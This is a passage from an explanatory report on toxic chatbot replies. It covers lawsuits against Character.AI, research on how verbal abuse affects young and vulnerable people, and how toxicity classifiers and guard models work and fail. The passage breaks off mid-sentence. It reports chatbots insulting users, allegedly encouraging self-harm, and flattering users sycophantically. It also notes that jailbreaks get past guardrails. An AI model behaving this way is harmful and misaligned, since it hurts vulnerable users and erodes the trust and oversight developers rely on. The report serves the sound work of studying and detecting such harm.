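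The state has yet to prove these allegations. As Horwitz notes, the circumstances of the chats are unclear, and the filing doesn't give the ages of all the users, though the state alleges that at least some were children. The earlier part of each conversation matters because Character.AI lets people create characters by supplying a description and sample dialogue. A user might have been talking to a bully that another user had invented, or might have asked for insults. The company didn't immediately respond to Reuters, but has said that it prioritizes users' safety.

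If the passages are accurate, they closely fit the argument about disclosure, because the chatbot attacked the first user's looks after the user had mentioned them. But two passages that a prosecutor selected can't show how often this happens, or whether it happens more to young users than to others.

Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chats for under-18s from 24 November 2025, although Coleman says children can get around this with a false birthdate. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and couldn't. This is weak evidence about the earlier version because Character.AI has changed since 2025, and one reporter's test would probably miss a rare reply anyway.

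The best-known case against the company involves affection more than contempt. In 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI and Google. She alleged that a chatbot he had become intensely attached to had encouraged him. Both companies settled in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot contributed to his death. Moen (2026) reviewed court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, published on an app maker's website, and found that no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October.

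### What verbal abuse does to children

The evidence on insults from people is much stronger. *Comparative Relationships between Physical and Verbal Abuse of Children, Life Course Mental Well-being and Trends in Exposure* (Bellis, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven surveys of 20,687 adults in England and Wales. The table compares people who recalled physical or verbal abuse in childhood with people who recalled neither.

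| Abuse recalled from childhood | Odds of low mental well-being as an adult, multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Physical only | 1.52 |
| Verbal only | 1.64 |
| Both | 2.15 |

If 16 percent of people without such memories have low well-being, multiplying the odds by 1.64 raises the share to about 24 percent. Verbal abuse was linked to low well-being later in life about as strongly as physical abuse was.

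*Sticks, Stones, and Hurtful Words* (Teicher, Samson and colleagues, 2006) had found something similar among 554 Americans aged 18 to 22 who answered advertisements. Verbal aggression from parents was associated with moderate to large differences in symptoms such as depression, anxiety and anger (by the usual convention, about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations or more). These differences were comparable to those associated with witnessing domestic violence.

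In *Hurtful Words* (2010), Teicher and colleagues surveyed 848 young adults who had no history of physical or sexual abuse or domestic violence. Verbal abuse from other children was linked to about as many symptoms as verbal abuse from parents. More abuse was linked to more symptoms, most strongly when it happened in the middle school years, roughly ages 11 to 14. These findings matter for chatbots because chatbots resemble classmates more than parents.

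All three studies asked adults to recall their childhood, and depressed people may remember theirs as harsher than it was. Families that shout may also pass on genes for anxiety, or be poor, or both. Such studies can't separate the effects of genes and poverty from those of the insults.

For *Concurrent and Longitudinal Contribution of Exposure to Bullying in Childhood to Mental Health*, Singham, Viding and colleagues (2017) followed 11,108 twins in Britain from age 11 to 16. Identical twins share their genes and home, so if the more heavily bullied twin is also the more anxious one, neither genes nor family can explain the difference. For each standard deviation of extra bullying at 11, a twin was 0.27 standard deviations more anxious at the time and 0.12 two years later. After five years, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in anxiety, though some effects on paranoid and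 disorganized thinking remained.

Bullying probably causes distress, but its effect on anxiety is smaller than the retrospective surveys might suggest, and it fades. Bullying also includes physical attacks and exclusion, so insults alone may account for only part of the effect.

### Does this carry over to machines?

The research on verbal abuse concerns repeated attacks by people who matter to the child and whom the child can't avoid. A toxic reply from an ordinary assistant is usually a single event, and OpenAI's forecast implies fewer than one a year for someone who reads 20 replies a day. The finding that more abuse goes with more symptoms gives little reason to expect lasting harm from so little exposure.

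A companion chatbot could come much closer to real abuse. A cruel character might belittle a user every evening for months, and the user might care what it says. Unlike a child with an abusive parent, though, the user could delete the app.

Being excluded by a computer seems to hurt, at least at first, even when people know it is a computer. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2004), Zadro, Williams and Richardson had adults play Cyberball, a ball-tossing game, and told some of them that the other players were controlled by a computer. After a few minutes of not being thrown the ball, the players who knew this still reported a lower sense of belonging, control and self-esteem, and the drop was about as large as for those who believed they were playing with people.

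No study seems to have tracked how young people feel a month after a chatbot insults them. Researchers couldn't ethically assign a child to months of abuse, but they could ask volunteers to share their chat records and fill in short weekly mood questionnaires. They could then compare each person's weeks with and without toxic replies, which would control for stable differences between users. Hostile users would still complicate the comparison, because a bad mood can make a user angry, and that anger can provoke a toxic reply.

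### Adults in distress, eating disorders and old age

Age is only one source of vulnerability. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10 percent of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent for companionship. One in five adults under 30 uses them for emotional support, according to the center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

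Depressed people may be especially sensitive to criticism. Hooley and Teasdale (1989), in *Predictors of Relapse in Unipolar Depressives*, followed 39 patients for nine months after hospital treatment for depression. The best single predictor of relapse was how critical the patients thought their spouse was of them. The sample was small, and patients who were still unwell may have perceived more criticism, so perceived criticism may not have caused the relapses. Criticism from a chatbot may also affect people differently than criticism from a spouse. Still, the result is a reason for developers to worry about a contemptuous tone with depressed users, even when the advice is sound.

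For eating disorders, the relevant insults are about weight. *Experiences of Weight Teasing in Adolescence and Weight-Related Outcomes in Adulthood* (Puhl, Wall and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,830 Americans for 15 years. Women whose family or peers had teased them about their weight as teenagers were more likely to binge eat, diet and have a poor body image in their early thirties. There were fewer such associations for men. The participants reported the teasing when they were young, which is stronger evidence than adults' memories of it, but something else may have led to both the teasing and the later problems. If the allegations in Kentucky are true, a chatbot made this kind of remark to someone who was already unhappy about their body.

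Evidence is thinnest for isolated older people. They are less likely than young adults to turn to chatbots for emotional support, and studies of companion technology for this group have mostly examined whether it relieves loneliness. The closest evidence concerns condescension by people rather than chatbots. *Elderspeak Communication* (Williams, Herman and colleagues, 2009) analysed videos of nursing staff with 20 residents who had dementia. When staff used the sing-song baby talk often directed at older people, the probability that a resident would resist care was 0.55, compared with 0.26 for normal adult speech. Staff may have switched to baby talk because a resident was already upset, which would explain some of the gap. But residents who can't easily say that a tone is insulting may still react to it.

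### Do teenagers shrug off insults from a machine?

One objection is that most teenagers know what a chatbot is. They see it get facts wrong, share screenshots of its mistakes and provoke it for fun. If a program that can't count the letters in a word calls them idiots, they might just find it funny. Li and colleagues' young participants rated most of the remarks they found toxic as low risk, even though those remarks came from people.

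The objection is probably right about most users and most insults, but it is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the risk. Knowing they were dealing with a computer didn't protect the adults in the Cyberball experiment or the teenagers whose posts about AI companions Namvarpour and colleagues studied. People may also hide how much an insult bothers them, which makes a survey of opinions a poor test.

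Harm can be concentrated in a few people. Suppose 1,000 teenagers receive the same contemptuous reply: 950 laugh, 45 feel bad for an evening, and five are already thinking about suicide. A developer deciding how much effort to spend on preventing the reply should think mostly about those five. The relational view of vulnerability fits this pattern better than the claim that teenagers as a group are fragile, which the evidence doesn't support.

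### Is flattery more dangerous than rudeness?

A more serious objection is that companies and their critics should worry about chatbots that are too nice. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is not rude. Bloomberg Government reports that in December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies to ask for stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs. The Setzer case also concerns alleged harm from a chatbot that professed love.

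Complying with a request can also be dangerous, even in a friendly tone. The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* summarizes tests of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In those tests, ChatGPT returned harmful content for more than half of 1,200 prompts, and some of that content encouraged disordered eating.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. Flattery is hard for users to guard against because they like it, whereas an insult makes most of them suspicious.

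For the typical user, flattery is probably a larger danger than abuse because it is much more common. Even if an abusive reply did ten times as much harm as a flattering one, flattery would do more harm overall if it were a thousand times as frequent. Abuse could be the larger danger for someone who is already convinced of their own worthlessness. That person may believe an insult but distrust praise, so a single contemptuous reply at a bad moment might do more harm than weeks of compliments.

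The two can also make each other worse. A lonely boy whose AI companion has praised him every day for a year has reason to value its opinion. If a change of model or a hostile turn in the conversation then leads it to say "You were always pathetic", he will take that as his closest friend's judgment of him.

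## How do toxicity detectors work, and where do they fail?

If only one reply in ten thousand is toxic, finding it by hand is impractical, so detection is left to software. Most detectors are classifiers trained on rated comments, guard models that apply a policy, or general language models prompted to judge whether a reply is toxic. The design affects who decides what counts as toxic and how easily a developer can change the threshold.

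### Classifiers trained on rated comments

Perspective API and Detoxify, its most widely used open alternative, learned from comments that people had labelled. Such a program splits a text into tokens, turns them into numbers and combines these into a single number $z$, which it converts to a score between 0 and 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the program until its scores fit the raters' answers. If a share $q$ of raters called a comment toxic, as in the Wikipedia labels of Wulczyn and colleagues, the adjustments reduce the loss

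$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. The program never receives a definition of toxicity. It learns whichever words and patterns went with the raters' "toxic" answers, including patterns that have nothing to do with rudeness.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API returns six scores, but most researchers used only the toxicity score and chose their own threshold, often without reporting it. They also point out that the API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. That is roughly 85 words, so the API could miss an insult at the end of a long chatbot reply.

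Detoxify was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It would probably mislabel "Damn, that's a good essay" as toxic.

### Guard models that apply a policy

A guard model checks the user's message and the chatbot's reply for forbidden content. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard learned their makers' categories of such content during training. Newer guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral, apply a policy that the developer writes.

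According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system prompt, the model reasons about the text, and its answer ends with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". A developer could write "Flag any reply that belittles the user, unless the user asked for a roast". They could revise that rule within hours, whereas changing what a classifier flags as toxic requires a new set of labelled examples.

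This flexibility has drawbacks. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning takes time and computing power. For its own services, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that a reasoning model then checks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the guard mainly to developers who lack labelled examples or can wait for a careful answer.

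A one-word verdict has no threshold to adjust. Developers can work around this with the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible words:

$$s=\frac{P(\text{VIOLATION})}{P(\text{VIOLATION})+P(\text{SAFE})}.$$

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 or 1, presumably because the reasoning reaches a verdict before the model gives a score. Suppose 8 percent of harmless replies score 0.99, along with most of the toxic ones. A developer who wants fewer false alarms would have to set the flagging threshold above 0.99, and would then miss most of the toxic replies.

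Iris Content Guard, made by the company Reflection, returns a score for each of 14 categories of harm rather than a written verdict. It flags a text if any score reaches 0.5. To set a stricter limit, a developer can run it on texts already known to be safe and choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than, say, 5 percent of them.

Most guards check only the complete reply, so the user either waits for the verdict or sees the reply before it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard that gives a new score after every token. It stops the reply when one score reaches 0.975 or two scores in a row reach 0.70. With scores of 0.10, 0.75, 0.40, 0.72 and 0.81, it would continue past the lone 0.75 and stop at the fifth token.

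Lenin and colleagues also found that the first version of their guard based its classifications mostly on the user's message, not the reply. When they tested it on pairs of replies to the same message, one safe and one unsafe, it classified both correctly in only 13.9 percent of pairs. Nearly 98 percent of the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the message alone was usually enough to predict the label. Further training on 106,043 examples, in which half of the unsafe replies turned harmful partway through, cut false positives by 38 percent.

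Other guards share this weakness. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt swayed WildGuard's verdict on a reply in about 30 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for LLaDA-Guard, which they built themselves. If a user swears at a chatbot, a guard with this weakness might block the chatbot's calm reply.

### A general model as the judge

A developer can also ask an ordinary language model, without special training, whether a text is toxic. Yue gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question and four answer options that the Civil Comments raters had received, and counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as flags. The wording of the answers then serves as the threshold. Haiku flagged 22 percent of comments, although only 7.6 percent had been flagged by a majority of their raters.

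Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 lets Yue adjust the threshold. Flagging only the highest-rated 7.6 percent of comments would produce the right number of flags, but not necessarily on the right comments.

Alignment training seems to help a model recognize toxicity. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, tested models on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written sentences whose toxicity is mostly implicit. Llama 3.1 8B without alignment training missed no toxic sentences, but only because it flagged too much, including 53 percent of the harmless sentences. The version with alignment training also missed none, and it flagged 1.1 percent of the harmless ones.

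That is an excellent result, but ToxiGen has been public since 2022, so the models may have seen it in training. Real comments are also messier than ToxiGen's examples. Haiku, a much newer model, flagged about 19 percent of the news comments that raters had called harmless.

### How current guard models score

Developers of guard models usually report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

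$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The table gives results that Lek and colleagues published in September 2026, multiplied by 100. BeaverTails contains answers to risky questions, labelled by people as safe or unsafe. PHTest contains harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito.

| Guard model | Maker | F1 on replies (BeaverTails) | Harmless requests cleared (PHTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
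| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | 67.8 | 94.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta | 69.8 | 93.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Google | 68.8 | 89.8% |
| NemoGuard 8B | NVIDIA | 77.1 | 80.3% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | IBM | 81.1 | 73.3% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | Lek and colleagues | 82.2 | 87.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 84.1 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Alibaba | 86.6 | 80.2% |

Meta's guard models rarely block harmless requests, but they miss a lot of harmful content. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 53 percent of harmful replies across five datasets, compared with 72 percent for WildGuard.

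Newer guards have scores from other tests. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averaged 81.8 on seven collections of replies in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), and HaloGuard 2.0 averaged 83.6 on six in its makers' report. Ovalle and colleagues give Iris Content Guard an F1 of 89.0 for replies. With thresholds set to flag at most 5 percent of safe replies, it caught 93.2 percent of harmful ones, and Shieldstral, the runner-up, caught 65.7 percent. The general model GLM-5.3-Flash had the second-best F1, 81.3, but caught only 48.3 percent under that limit because its scores were close together.

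Iris probably leads partly because Reflection wrote the policy, built the test and trained Iris on that policy, whereas most competitors only had the policy in their prompt. The best general model did slightly better than Iris on public collections from which the researchers had removed items whose labels conflicted with the policy.

Scores from different reports are hard to compare, even when the test has the same name. Llama Guard 3 scored 88.6 on SafeRLHF in Lek and colleagues' table and 44.9 in *RealGuard*, though the two papers' figures for BeaverTails differ by only 0.1. The papers probably used different versions of SafeRLHF or different labels.

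A guard's threshold can matter as much as its training. On ToxicChat, a dataset of users' messages rather than chatbots' replies, Qwen3Guard 4B was best at ranking toxic messages above harmless ones. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 69, behind NemoGuard's 77. Ovalle and colleagues advise developers to start at 0.5 and adjust the threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

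The tests behind these scores mostly cover dangerous content such as weapons, crime and self-harm, with hate and harassment among many categories, so none of the scores measures how well a guard detects rudeness. A guard could do well on all of them and still allow a reply like "the full explanation would be beyond you". A written policy against belittling the user might help a guard catch that reply, but someone would have to test it on rude replies to find out.

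### Why most alarms are false when toxicity is rare

Suppose 100 replies in a million are toxic, which is close to the rate of harassment OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. A detector with a recall of 90 percent catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless replies. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are correct, a precision of about 0.9 percent.

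In general, if a share $\pi$ of replies is toxic, a detector with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ has a precision of

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

| False positive rate | Toxic replies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The table's figures are optimistic because they hold recall at 90 percent. Raising the threshold to lower the false positive rate usually means catching fewer toxic replies too.

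The problem is hard to see in tests where much of the collection is toxic. If half the texts are toxic, the detector with a 1 percent false positive rate has a precision of 99 percent. Recall alone is even less informative, since a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100 percent. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* calls recall the critical measure for safety and reports that a Qwen guard had the highest recall of 14 models, at 84 percent. At the rates in this example, a developer who chose a guard by recall alone could get thousands of false alarms for every hundred toxic replies.

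A second detector can check what the first one flags, as OpenAI does when a reasoning model checks what its small classifiers select. If the second detector also had a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, 81 toxic replies and about 100 harmless ones would remain flagged, and precision would rise to 45 percent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because detectors tend to wrongly flag the same harmless replies.

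To be 95 percent confident that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.01 percent, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 harmless replies without a false alarm.

The same detector is far more precise where toxicity is common. In hostile role-play, where perhaps one reply in ten is toxic, a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent give a precision of 91 percent.

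### How the word "you" misleads language models

These calculations treat every harmless text as equally likely to cause a false alarm. Yue's October 2026 study of 1.25 million news comments found that false alarms can depend heavily on a single common word. Claude Haiku flagged 12 percent of non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51 percent of those that contained four or more such words. A single human rater, judged against the majority of the others, flagged 6 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second.

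Comments with many "you"s might be ruder, so Yue changed only the pronouns. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among replies that came deep in a discussion and that few or no raters had called toxic, replacing "you" with "they" cut the share Haiku flagged from 28.4 to 19.5 percent. Changing "they" to "you" in similar comments raised the share from 9.8 to 14.6 percent. The pronoun itself therefore caused some of the false alarms, though other features of comments that address someone may have contributed.

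Even when they flagged no more comments than the raters did, all seven language models in the study flagged harmless comments with four or more "you"s 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. Detoxify's ratio was 3.2, but it raised so few false alarms that the effect was small. A plausible reason for the bias is that many stock insults start with "you", so the word is a useful clue, but the models rely on it too much.

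Researchers often ask whether discussions get nastier as people reply to each other, and the bias changed the answer. With each further level of reply, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the raters' labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Deep replies address someone more often. Among harmless comments, 61 percent of those six or more levels down contain a "you", compared with 23 percent of those that start a thread. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the false rise steeper, as did letting it reason for longer.

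Chatbots say "you" all the time, so this bias could have been a serious problem for checking their replies. Yue also had Haiku label 78,874 turns of conversations between people and chatbots. Among the safe turns, however, those with a "you" were flagged no more often than the rest, although turns with three or more were flagged somewhat more often than turns with none. Perhaps "you" stands out less where most turns contain it. These results come from one collection, so a developer with a different model or kind of chatbot should repeat the check.

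### Why high agreement can hide a bias

Researchers usually validate a detector by how well it agrees with human raters. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

Suppose raters call 100 of 1,000 comments toxic. Two detectors each catch 80 of these and wrongly flag 20 harmless comments. Both agree with the raters on 960 comments and have a kappa of 0.78, which most researchers would accept. But the first detector's wrong flags are scattered at random, while all of the second's fall on comments that say "you". Kappa doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated from the number of mistakes, regardless of which comments they fall on.

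Yue proved that this problem persists even when a detector agrees very closely with the raters. A detector with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the raters did could still show anything from a fall of 1.30 percentage points per level of reply to a rise of 1.65.

The models in the study agreed with the raters less well than a single rater did, with kappas of 0.10 to 0.33 compared with 0.43. An ordinary check would have shown this, but not where the models went wrong. When all seven models flagged as many comments as the raters did, the two Claude models had the highest agreement and the largest false rise.

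A better check compares false positive rates between kinds of text, such as texts with and without the word "you". The same comparison shows whether a detector penalizes certain groups of people.

### Identity words and dialect

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that Perspective API scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. In comment sections, people often write "gay" as part of an attack, so a program trained on those comments can treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity. Jigsaw updated the software and published its scores for simple "I am a…" sentences that name different identities.

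The fix didn't fully carry over to other sentences, so a detector may learn to pass a published test without improving much elsewhere. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested the updated version and found that words such as "Black", "gay", "Muslim" and "feminist" still raised its scores. They also cite a 2020 finding that "I am a blind person" scored significantly higher than "I am a tall person".

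Dialect causes a similar problem. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that both human raters and automatic systems were more likely to label African American English as toxic. Better training can't solve this if the raters are biased, because a program that matches their ratings more closely will also reproduce their bias. Hartmann and colleagues say outsiders can't trace the source of such biases in Perspective API, because Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were or what instructions they followed.

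More recent studies in their review found that such detectors flag too much LGBTQ+ speech and too many reclaimed slurs. The studies also found that detectors miss real hatred against marginalized groups and sometimes label replies that oppose hatred as hateful. If a gay teenager asks a chatbot how to come out and the reply begins, "Plenty of gay men have had this conversation with their parents," a detector with this bias could block a kind reply that the teenager badly needs.

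Newer guard models may do better, but their makers publish little evidence on this. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard was 93 percent accurate on a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions. This test doesn't measure whether the model would flag a harmless message more often because of its dialect. A direct test would give the model the same harmless reply in two dialects, or with different identities named, and compare the scores.

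### Sarcasm and languages other than English

Detectors trained on comments are worst at catching contempt expressed in polite words. Hede and colleagues had people rate 219 passages from American news programmes for incivility, a broader idea than toxicity, on a scale from 1 (civil) to 10 (uncivil). One sarcastic MSNBC passage about the White House averaged 7.5, but Perspective API gave it 0.12 out of 1. People also judged MSNBC's programme less civil than the one on PBS, but Perspective ranked them in the opposite order. The hint that "everyone knows whether you've worked hard", which young readers in China flagged and adults let pass, is also hard to detect because its wording is polite.

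General language models seem much better at this, if the results on ToxiGen are any guide. But ToxiGen's sentences mostly disparage groups of people, and each can be understood on its own, whereas some chatbot replies are cruel only in light of the user's message.

Toxicity detectors perform worse and less consistently outside English. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective API gives German texts significantly higher toxicity scores than texts in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite the opposite error in Hindi, where an abusive word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A company that used a threshold of 0.5 for every language would block too many harmless German replies and let the Hindi insult through. Subtracting each language's average score, as *Omnilingual MT* does, would help with the German texts, but the detector would still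 miss Hindi words it hasn't learned.

Guard models cover more languages than they used to, though some, such as Iris Content Guard, are still meant only for English. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 has an average F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages, compared with 78.1 for the best competitor in its makers' test. A guard with a high average can still work poorly in some languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard's languages with general exam questions instead of texts to classify. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger version scored 85 percent in Spanish and 60 percent in Yoruba, so it probably also misses more insults in Yoruba.

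### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users after February and isn't offering to help existing users move to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review of 241 papers shows how much research depended on Perspective API. Besides the work on language models, 83 papers used it as a benchmark for other detectors, and 50 used it to study online discussions. Only 18 mainly critiqued it.

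One problem with this dependence was that results could change without anyone noticing. Jigsaw periodically retrained the software and didn't let researchers keep using an older version. In 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known comparison. A new model could therefore look less toxic than an old one just because researchers had tested it later.

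Retraining sometimes improved a detector, because slurs and coded insults change. But a researcher comparing new scores with old ones needs to know which version of the detector produced each.

A deeper problem was that the process was circular. Developers used Perspective API to remove toxic text from training data, researchers used it to label examples for new detectors, and both then used it to grade the finished systems. Suppose Perspective API mistakes a harmless dialect for abuse. With no person checking that mistake, the filter removes the dialect from the training data, the new model seldom writes it, and the model gets a better toxicity score for leaving it out.

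Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper used ToxiGen prompts to test a way of making models less toxic, and measured success with Perspective API. The share of Llama 3.1's outputs that the API scored above 0.5 fell from 39.5 to 20 percent. But the API often misses implicit toxicity, which makes up most of ToxiGen. Some of the fall may therefore mean that the model's toxicity became subtler, and only human raters could tell how much.

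Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections. Researchers will be able to use these scores to compare a new detector with Perspective on those texts, but not to score new text. None of the replacements that Hartmann and colleagues considered has both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures. For example, OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service under the same name. Results from a guard model that is given a written policy also depend on the policy's exact wording, so researchers would have to publish that too.

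Yue proposes keeping people involved by having them correct a sample of the detector's output. Applied to counting toxic replies, the method estimates their total number as

$$\hat T=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i+\sum_{i\in S}\frac{Z_i-p_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that reply $i$ is toxic, $S$ is the sample that people check, $Z_i$ is their verdict (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) and $\pi_i$ is the chance that reply $i$ had of entering the sample. The second sum removes the detector's errors on average, however bad the detector is. For the news comments, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise.

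Toxic replies from chatbots are much rarer, which makes the correction less precise. In the example of a million replies, the detector misses 10 toxic ones. Suppose it assigns a probability of zero to every reply it clears, and people check one in a hundred of those. They would read about 9,900 replies and have a 90 percent chance of finding none of the 10. Each one they did find would add 100 to the estimate. A developer who wants to know how many toxic replies a detector misses would have to pay people to read many more harmless replies, or concentrate the sample on conversations where toxicity is more likely, such as quarrels and hostile role-play.

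## Why run a toxicity detector on a model that is already trained to be polite?

A detector that raises a hundred false alarms for every toxic reply it catches may still be worth running. In their 2024 survey, Dong and colleagues argue that developers should check live conversations even if a model learned from text with little toxicity and did well in tests before release. They don't set the argument out formally, but it amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

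1. Language models serve young or vulnerable people.
2. They sometimes produce toxic text that the task didn't need.
3. Training doesn't remove all of it.
4. Developers should therefore check replies while people are using the model.

### Do the premises hold?

Vulnerable people use general assistants, since nearly two-thirds of American teenagers use chatbots. They are less likely to use a program that writes code for a bank's engineers. The case for a detector also assumes that a toxic reply hurts vulnerable people more than others, and the evidence for that is mostly indirect.

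The Gemini message and the mistranslations show that the second premise is true, though OpenAI's forecasts suggest that such text is rare in ordinary use.

The third reason is the best supported. Alignment training makes abuse unlikely but not impossible, and recent attempts to remove toxicity from a model's internals have also left much of it in place.

### The missing premise

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless checking prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a share $\pi$ of replies is toxic, and a detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$. If a toxic reply does harm $h$ and a false alarm costs $c$, checking is worthwhile when

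$$\pi r h>(1-\pi)fc,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{h}{c}>\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi r}.$$

If 100 in a million replies are toxic, a detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate catches 90 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, or about 111 for each toxic reply caught. The check is therefore worth running only if a toxic reply is at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm. This ignores the cost of computing and assumes that catching a toxic reply prevents all of its harm. The check easily passes this test if a false alarm only makes the model write a second draft, which briefly delays the user, but it probably fails if a false alarm sends a warning to a parent.

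Better training lowers $\pi$, which makes the check harder to justify. The same detector would be worth running on hostile role-play in which one reply in ten is toxic, even if a toxic reply were only a tenth as bad as a false alarm. The case for checking is therefore much stronger for some companion chatbots than for an assistant that mostly helps with spreadsheets.

Dong and colleagues cite a finding that several external guardrails only slightly reduced the success of jailbreaks, which seems to count against their conclusion. But a person who jailbreaks a model is trying to get forbidden text past the filter. A filter that fails to stop them may still catch an accidental insult in a reply to a student who asks about retirement income.

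### Where a detector can sit

Developers can use a detector at several stages, and each has a different blind spot.

| Stage | What the detector can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove abusive documents before the model learns from them | Stop the model from producing abuse in some other way |
| Tests before release | Show which prompts lead to toxic replies | Cover situations that the testers didn't think of |
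| The user's message | Notice distress or a request for abuse | Predict an insult that nobody provoked |
| The model's reply | Stop an insult before the user reads it | Recognize every insult, or avoid delay |
| Stored conversations | Find patterns, such as a character that belittles users every evening | Help the first person who was hurt |

The Michigan student's question to Gemini was harmless, so only a check on the reply could have stopped the message he received. But checking the reply alone misses insults that depend on what the user wrote, so a detector is most useful when it checks the reply together with the conversation before it.

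### What should happen after an alarm?

According to Dong and colleagues, a guardrail may block a reply or give the user a preset warning. They also describe two software packages with more options. NVIDIA's NeMo lets developers define what they consider toxic and script the chatbot's response. Guardrails AI writes a corrective prompt, has the model try again and checks the new reply.

When the detector flags an accidental insult, it is usually best to have the model write a second draft. Suppose 9 percent of a model's replies in a hostile scene are toxic. If the drafts are independent and the detector never misses, the first two will both be toxic only 0.8 percent of the time. A false alarm does little harm, because the user still gets an answer. But redrafting fails when the correct output is itself abusive, as in a faithful translation of a threat. In that case, it is better to warn the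 user that the text contains abuse and then give the translation.

Blocking a toxic reply can also do harm. If a user has written about suicide and a bare refusal replaces a contemptuous draft, the user still receives a dismissive reply.

Referring a conversation to a human moderator suits the rare cases in which someone seems to be in danger. A moderator may understand the context better than a program, but can't approve every reply before it appears and has to read a private conversation. When toxicity is rare, most alarms are false, so a company that sent every alarm to a moderator would mostly pay for the reading of harmless conversations.

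### A stricter threshold for minors

The same reasoning about costs gives a rule for choosing a threshold. If a detector's score $p$ is the true probability that a reply is toxic, showing the reply costs $ph$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)c$. The developer should block it when

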